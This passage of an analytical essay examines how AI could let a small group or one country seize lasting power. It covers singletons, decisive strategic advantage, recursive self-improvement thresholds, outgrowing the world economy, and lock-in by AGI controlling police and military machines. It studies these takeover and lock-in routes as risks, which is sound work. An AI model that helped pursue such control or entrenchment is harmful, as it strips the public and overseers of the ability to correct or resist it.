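Finally, nearly everyone who has power today would lose it if a small group took control, including voters and most politicians, generals and billionaires. Together they could probably stop almost anyone. But as in Ingham and Lovett's model, each would have to expect the others to act. They would also have to notice the danger in time, which may be hard if AI development is fast or secret. 80,000 Hours also worries that warnings could backfire, because a powerful group that thinks another is about to seize control may try to do so first.

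### A slow change or a sudden one

Davidson and colleagues describe a sudden seizure of power that depends on slower changes. An army could spend ten years replacing soldiers with machines without incident, and then its commander could take control of the country in a day. 80,000 Hours thinks the process could involve both sudden and gradual change. A seizure of power could come early, as one step towards a much greater concentration, or late, after wealth and influence had already gathered in a few hands.

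Kulveit and colleagues expect human influence to decline gradually and argue that this could be just as dangerous, because no single step would look like an emergency. They also expect the decline to become effectively irreversible, which would be hysteresis without a sudden drop in influence. People who wanted their influence back would need some way to apply pressure, but by then they might have no work to withhold and no realistic chance of a successful uprising.

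None of these writers identifies a level of automation or ownership at which control changes hands. Kulveit and colleagues do suggest what to measure, including the share of output that AI produces, how many major corporate decisions it makes, and how complex laws have become. These measures could reveal a gradual loss of influence while there was still time to respond. They would give less warning of a coup. The number of armed machines that obey a single person would be more useful for that.

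## Whether one actor could gain a lasting lead over the whole world

Other countries would still limit the power of someone who used AI to seize one country. The strongest claim about thresholds is that a large enough lead in AI would remove this limit too, and that nobody could reverse the result.

### One decision-maker at the top

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says this agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. It wouldn't have to plan the supply of everyday goods like tomatoes, so the limits on central planning don't rule it out.

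A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could oppose would all be singletons. Bostrom also includes a moral code that everybody enforces on everybody else, provided it makes the whole world coordinate its actions. Nobody could change the code alone, so Dahl's M might be near zero for every person in such a singleton.

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could control the results of competition. Suppose some AI-run businesses put everything they earn into growth, while others spend a little on things people enjoy. If the first kind grows 1 percent a year faster, its share of the economy rises from a millionth to half in about 1,400 years, whether or not anyone likes the result. A country that taxed these businesses would fall behind countries that didn't. A singleton has no competitors, so it could tax them everywhere and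 change which kinds of business, or which kinds of being, survive and multiply. It could also prevent arms races and a race to use up the resources of space.

Bostrom writes only that such problems "may be unsolvable" while many independent agencies remain at the top. His caution seems right, since every member of the United Nations has ratified the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, without a world government to force them. But substitutes for those chemicals were fairly cheap, and a treaty against faster growth would have to hold for centuries while anyone who cheated got richer.

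Nick Bostrom thinks a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, will more likely than not form eventually, partly because people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from bands to city-states to nations. The recent record is more mixed, since the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

### How a lead in research could become decisive

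In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. An actor with this advantage might still be too cautious or too decent to use it.

The usual account of how one actor gains such a lead begins with AI that can do AI research. Better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. Bostrom's argument then depends on how long the leading project takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with how far behind its nearest rival is. If the transition takes a week and the rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it takes ten years, the rival starts six months late and both projects are in the transition together for most of that time.

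The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why this doesn't follow. They measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power developers need to train a model to a given level. With the number of researchers and computers held fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if

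ε₁ + ε₂ε₃ > 1.

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. ε₁ is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the pace of further improvement, and it is low when the easy ideas have already been found. ε₂ is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities, and ε₃ is the effect of those capabilities on the pace of improvement.

If ε₁ is 0.4, ε₂ is 0.5 and ε₃ is 1 (invented figures), the total is 0.9. AI then helps improve itself, but the growth rate still falls over time. If ε₃ rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate keeps rising. The total can fall back below 1 if research runs short of something AI can't supply, such as chips for experiments, good data or human judgement about which ideas to try.

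### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might also dominate by growing faster than the rest of the world for long enough. If s is the leader's share of world output and s₀ its starting share, then

s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × exp(d × t),

where t is the number of years and d is the leader's advantage in yearly growth. With d = 0.10, for example, the leader might grow by 13 percent a year and everyone else by 3. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, one third as much as all other countries combined. To reach 90 percent, it would have to produce nine times as much as the others, so the ratio has to rise by a factor of 27. That takes ln 27/0.10, or about 33 years.

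| Share of world output, starting from 25% | Years needed if d = 0.10 | Years needed if d = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 3.7 |
| 75% | 22 | 7.3 |
| 90% | 33 | 11 |
| 99% | 57 | 19 |

The curve is smooth. With d = 0.10, the share grows by about 1.9 percentage points a year at the start, by 2.5 points when it reaches half, and by 0.9 points at 90 percent.

None of these shares marks the point where others lose the ability to resist. The United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods in 1945 and was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe. North Korea produces well under 0.1 percent of world output, but its nuclear weapons still make an invasion very dangerous. A leader with 60 percent of world output might be unable to coerce anyone who has such weapons, then become able to coerce everyone once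 it can find and destroy them. That would be a jump in M, but it would come from one military invention and could happen at almost any share.

### Trade, imitation and war

Tom Davidson examines this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. He expects growth to speed up as economies get larger, because a country with AI and robots can turn its output into more workers. His formula for a country's output is

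Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting output and k sets the pace. At each moment the growth rate is k times the country's output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, growing at 6 and 4 percent a year. After ten years the larger has 69 percent, after fifteen years 86 percent, and after sixteen years 93 percent. (Output would become infinite soon afterwards, so the formula has to fail before then.)

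Trade matters because countries that trade with each other grow as a unit. If the United States had 25 percent of world output and stopped trading with other countries, they could form a bloc with the other 75 percent and outgrow it. So Davidson's simplified model has a threshold at one half. A bloc that starts with 51 percent of output ends up with almost all of it, although the shares move slowly at first.

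Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States past half, to about 70 percent. But Britain's share peaked at only about a tenth. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, though an alliance counts as one actor only while its members act together.

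No country makes everything it needs, either. A United States cut off from trade would have to rediscover how ASML builds chip-making machines. Davidson replies that a leader could gradually separate its economy from the others, or accept a brief loss. If a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of the world's output.

He finds imitation a much stronger objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Suppose the leader starts with 25 percent of output and d = 0.10, but copying lowers d by 0.03 each time the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's doubles. The leader's share then levels off at about 77 percent and never reaches 90.

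To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, and those companies would lose money by obeying. Davidson also expects AI companies to compete to advise, say, German factories on building robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. He thinks a government would probably try to block all this only if a small group had taken it over in a coup, or if an alliance wanted to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

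A bloc that excludes others also sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal people outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. The same logic applies in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of ruling groups, described earlier, where the fear of being next can stop the first purge. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

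Davidson deliberately leaves out war, which may be the largest gap in his argument. A country that expects to lose its independence in ten years has reason to act while it still can. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* discusses a 2025 proposal that treats this incentive as a source of stability. States would deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that came close to achieving it. The threat works only if they can identify such a project and still damage it.

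Outgrowing the world would be harder for a company than for a country. In Davidson's sketch, a firm with a monopoly on the best AI buys $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before rivals catch up. If its capital doubles every month, it will have $512 trillion by then, compared with about $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Davidson himself estimated that capital would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the nine doublings would take about nine years. He later wrote that faster doubling had become more plausible to him.

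### Why leads are usually small

The economist Robin Hanson made the classic case against a runaway leader in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations spread across many firms that trade with and copy one another, so to gain a runaway lead, one team would have to improve faster than all of them combined. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is excellent at it, and will already be widely used when the excellent kind arrives. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year.

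*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the industrial revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, but argued that a modest lead could still be decisive. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. A three-year lead should then be enough if progress is ten times faster, and a lead of about four months if it is a hundred times faster.

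The leader could widen its lead without producing more ideas than everyone else combined, because it can use public ideas as well as its own. Suppose there are 900 public ideas, and the leader keeps 100 of its own secret while the runner-up keeps 50. The leader can use 1,000 ideas and the runner-up 950, so the leader makes faster progress and the gap widens. Kokotajlo put the chance of a decisive lead at 30 percent or more in a world like the one Christiano described.

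Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). A rival who gains 100 ideas a year needs a year to close a lead of 100 ideas, but a rival who gains 1,000 a year needs only about five weeks. If everyone speeds up tenfold, largely because of public research, a three-year lead shrinks to about four months unless the leader's secret stock of ideas also grows tenfold. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway with a strong wind behind them. The wind hardly changes the distance between the cars, but the second car covers it much sooner.

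Kokotajlo kept part of the conclusion. He thought a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start would probably still get a decisive lead. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might take over a government from inside instead of fighting it. By then, much of the disagreement was about whether a small organisation can gain control of a large one, which depends more on coups and lobbying than on the speed of research.

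### What the AI race looks like in 2026

Hanson and Christiano's view fits the public record of AI models well. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of a popular ranking by users for about a year from March 2023. Since then the lead has changed hands repeatedly. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook it the same month and has since lost the lead too.

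Followers have also stayed close. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best openly released AI models were, on average, about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Seven months is more than the four months that Kokotajlo thought would be enough, but his figure assumed a world already changing a hundred times faster than during the industrial revolution. At ten times the speed of the industrial revolution, the leader would need three years. The gap could also shrink as progress speeds up, for the reason Kokotajlo gave. But rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best model for its own research could have a longer lead than the rankings show.

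The record might be a weaker guide if AI's acceleration of AI research became self-sustaining. Using Epoch's index of AI capabilities, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain since coding agents arrived has been about 9 percent per point. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, short of the fourfold gain required.

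They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the loop has been getting stronger. Their estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and they stress how uncertain both the data and the model are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* illustrates the change by describing how the company's staff once pasted in short snippets of code from chatbots, while later coding agents could write entire files on their own.

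Crossing the threshold might not be obvious. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the same loop and finds that it can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be fast without being self-amplifying, if it comes from companies hiring more people and buying more chips.

Burtsev also shows that the whole field can cross the threshold when no single laboratory has. In his model, each laboratory has a reproduction number, which compares how much an improvement speeds up later research with how much harder that research has become. Above 1, improvements build on themselves. Suppose two identical laboratories each get 0.6 from their own improvements and 0.5 from the other's. Their combined number is 1.1, so progress accelerates, but if one gets slightly ahead, its lead shrinks because the shared improvements help the other catch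 up. If they share nothing and each gets 1.1 from its own work, the lead grows. Self-improving AI therefore favours a single winner mainly when the leader can keep its discoveries to itself.

### Making a lead permanent

Even a dominant actor might lose its position later. Stalin's rule over the Soviet Union and Mao's over China ended with their deaths. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could remove this limit. Finnveden and his co-authors say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run future, previously uncertain, narrows to far fewer possibilities.

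William MacAskill summarises their mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant government writes down the rules it wants to preserve and trains an AGI to enforce them. It gives the AGI control over police and military machines, and stores copies in many places so no single accident can destroy it. If anyone suspects that the working systems have drifted from their original goals, they can load an old copy and compare. MacAskill likens this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

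Finnveden and his co-authors think such institutions could last for millions of years or longer. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million.

A regime wouldn't need to be that safe from the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that can secure itself for only ten years, but uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. Suppose the risk of falling is 10 percent in the first period and halves in each later one. The regime then has about an 81 percent chance of never falling. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per period, it would certainly fall eventually. Whether power lasts depends on how quickly the risk declines, so the point of no return could come long before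 anyone has the means to rule forever.

A country could also make its lead last by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson points out that a country with 90 percent of world output could lose its lead once technology stopped improving and others caught up. If it had claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources by then, it would keep its advantage. He doesn't know whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than its share of those resources.

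All of this assumes that AGI is possible, that its makers can give it stable goals, that whoever controls it wants to lock in a particular future, and that no outside rival can interfere. MacAskill partly relaxes the last assumption, because several powers could each lock in their own rules if defence became much easier than attack.

Regimes also fail from within, when allies quarrel, officials cheat or heirs want something different. MacAskill answers that a ruler might live indefinitely, or design successors and citizens who share his values. He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Stalin wanted to rule personally, and so would each copy, which would give them reason to plot against one another despite their identical values. The argument works better for machines whose goal is to uphold a set of rules rather than to hold power themselves.

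Even then, the rules will have to cover situations that the people who wrote them never imagined. An old copy of the system can be used to check what its goals were, but it may have no good answer to questions about beings or technologies that didn't exist when developers trained it. Two copies that learned from different experiences might reach conflicting conclusions, with no higher authority to settle the matter. Developers may solve these problems, but nobody has run an institution of this kind for even a year, so estimates of how long one would last rest entirely on argument.

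### Whether a single controller would be so bad

A singleton could end arms races and wars between states, since no independent states with armies would remain. Bostrom adds that one created by agreement, before anyone had a decisive lead, might share the benefits of new technology more fairly than the winner of a race would. It could also leave most decisions to its inhabitants, as a liberal democracy does.

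But if a world state goes bad, all of civilisation does. Imagine ten equally large states, each with an independent 10 percent chance of becoming a tyranny. On average, a tenth of the world's people live under tyranny, and the chance that everybody does is one in ten billion. A world state with the same 10 percent risk has the same average, but the chance that everybody lives under tyranny is 10 percent. In that case, Bostrom points out, nobody could emigrate, no neighbour could intervene, and no better society would exist to copy or to overtake the failing one.

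The risk could well be higher than 10 percent if the controller came to power by force. MacAskill argues that people who seize control of the world are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator also never has to hear an argument against his moral views. Even a kind ruler would lock in one person's guess about what is good. Most people in 1700 accepted practices, such as slavery, that almost everyone now condemns, and a ruler who had locked in the values of that time would have prevented the change.

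The case for a singleton is therefore strongest if it is democratic and people can still alter it, but the routes that make a singleton most likely, such as winning a race in secret, seem the least likely to produce that kind. States might get some of the benefits without one. MacAskill suggests treaties that AI systems enforce inside both countries, if each side can verify what the other's systems will do. Kokotajlo now favours a related approach. Lawfare describes *AI 2040*, a plan he wrote with several co-authors, in which the United States and China make their AI research transparent to each other so that neither has to race. Such an agreement would restrain both countries while leaving each able to resist the other.
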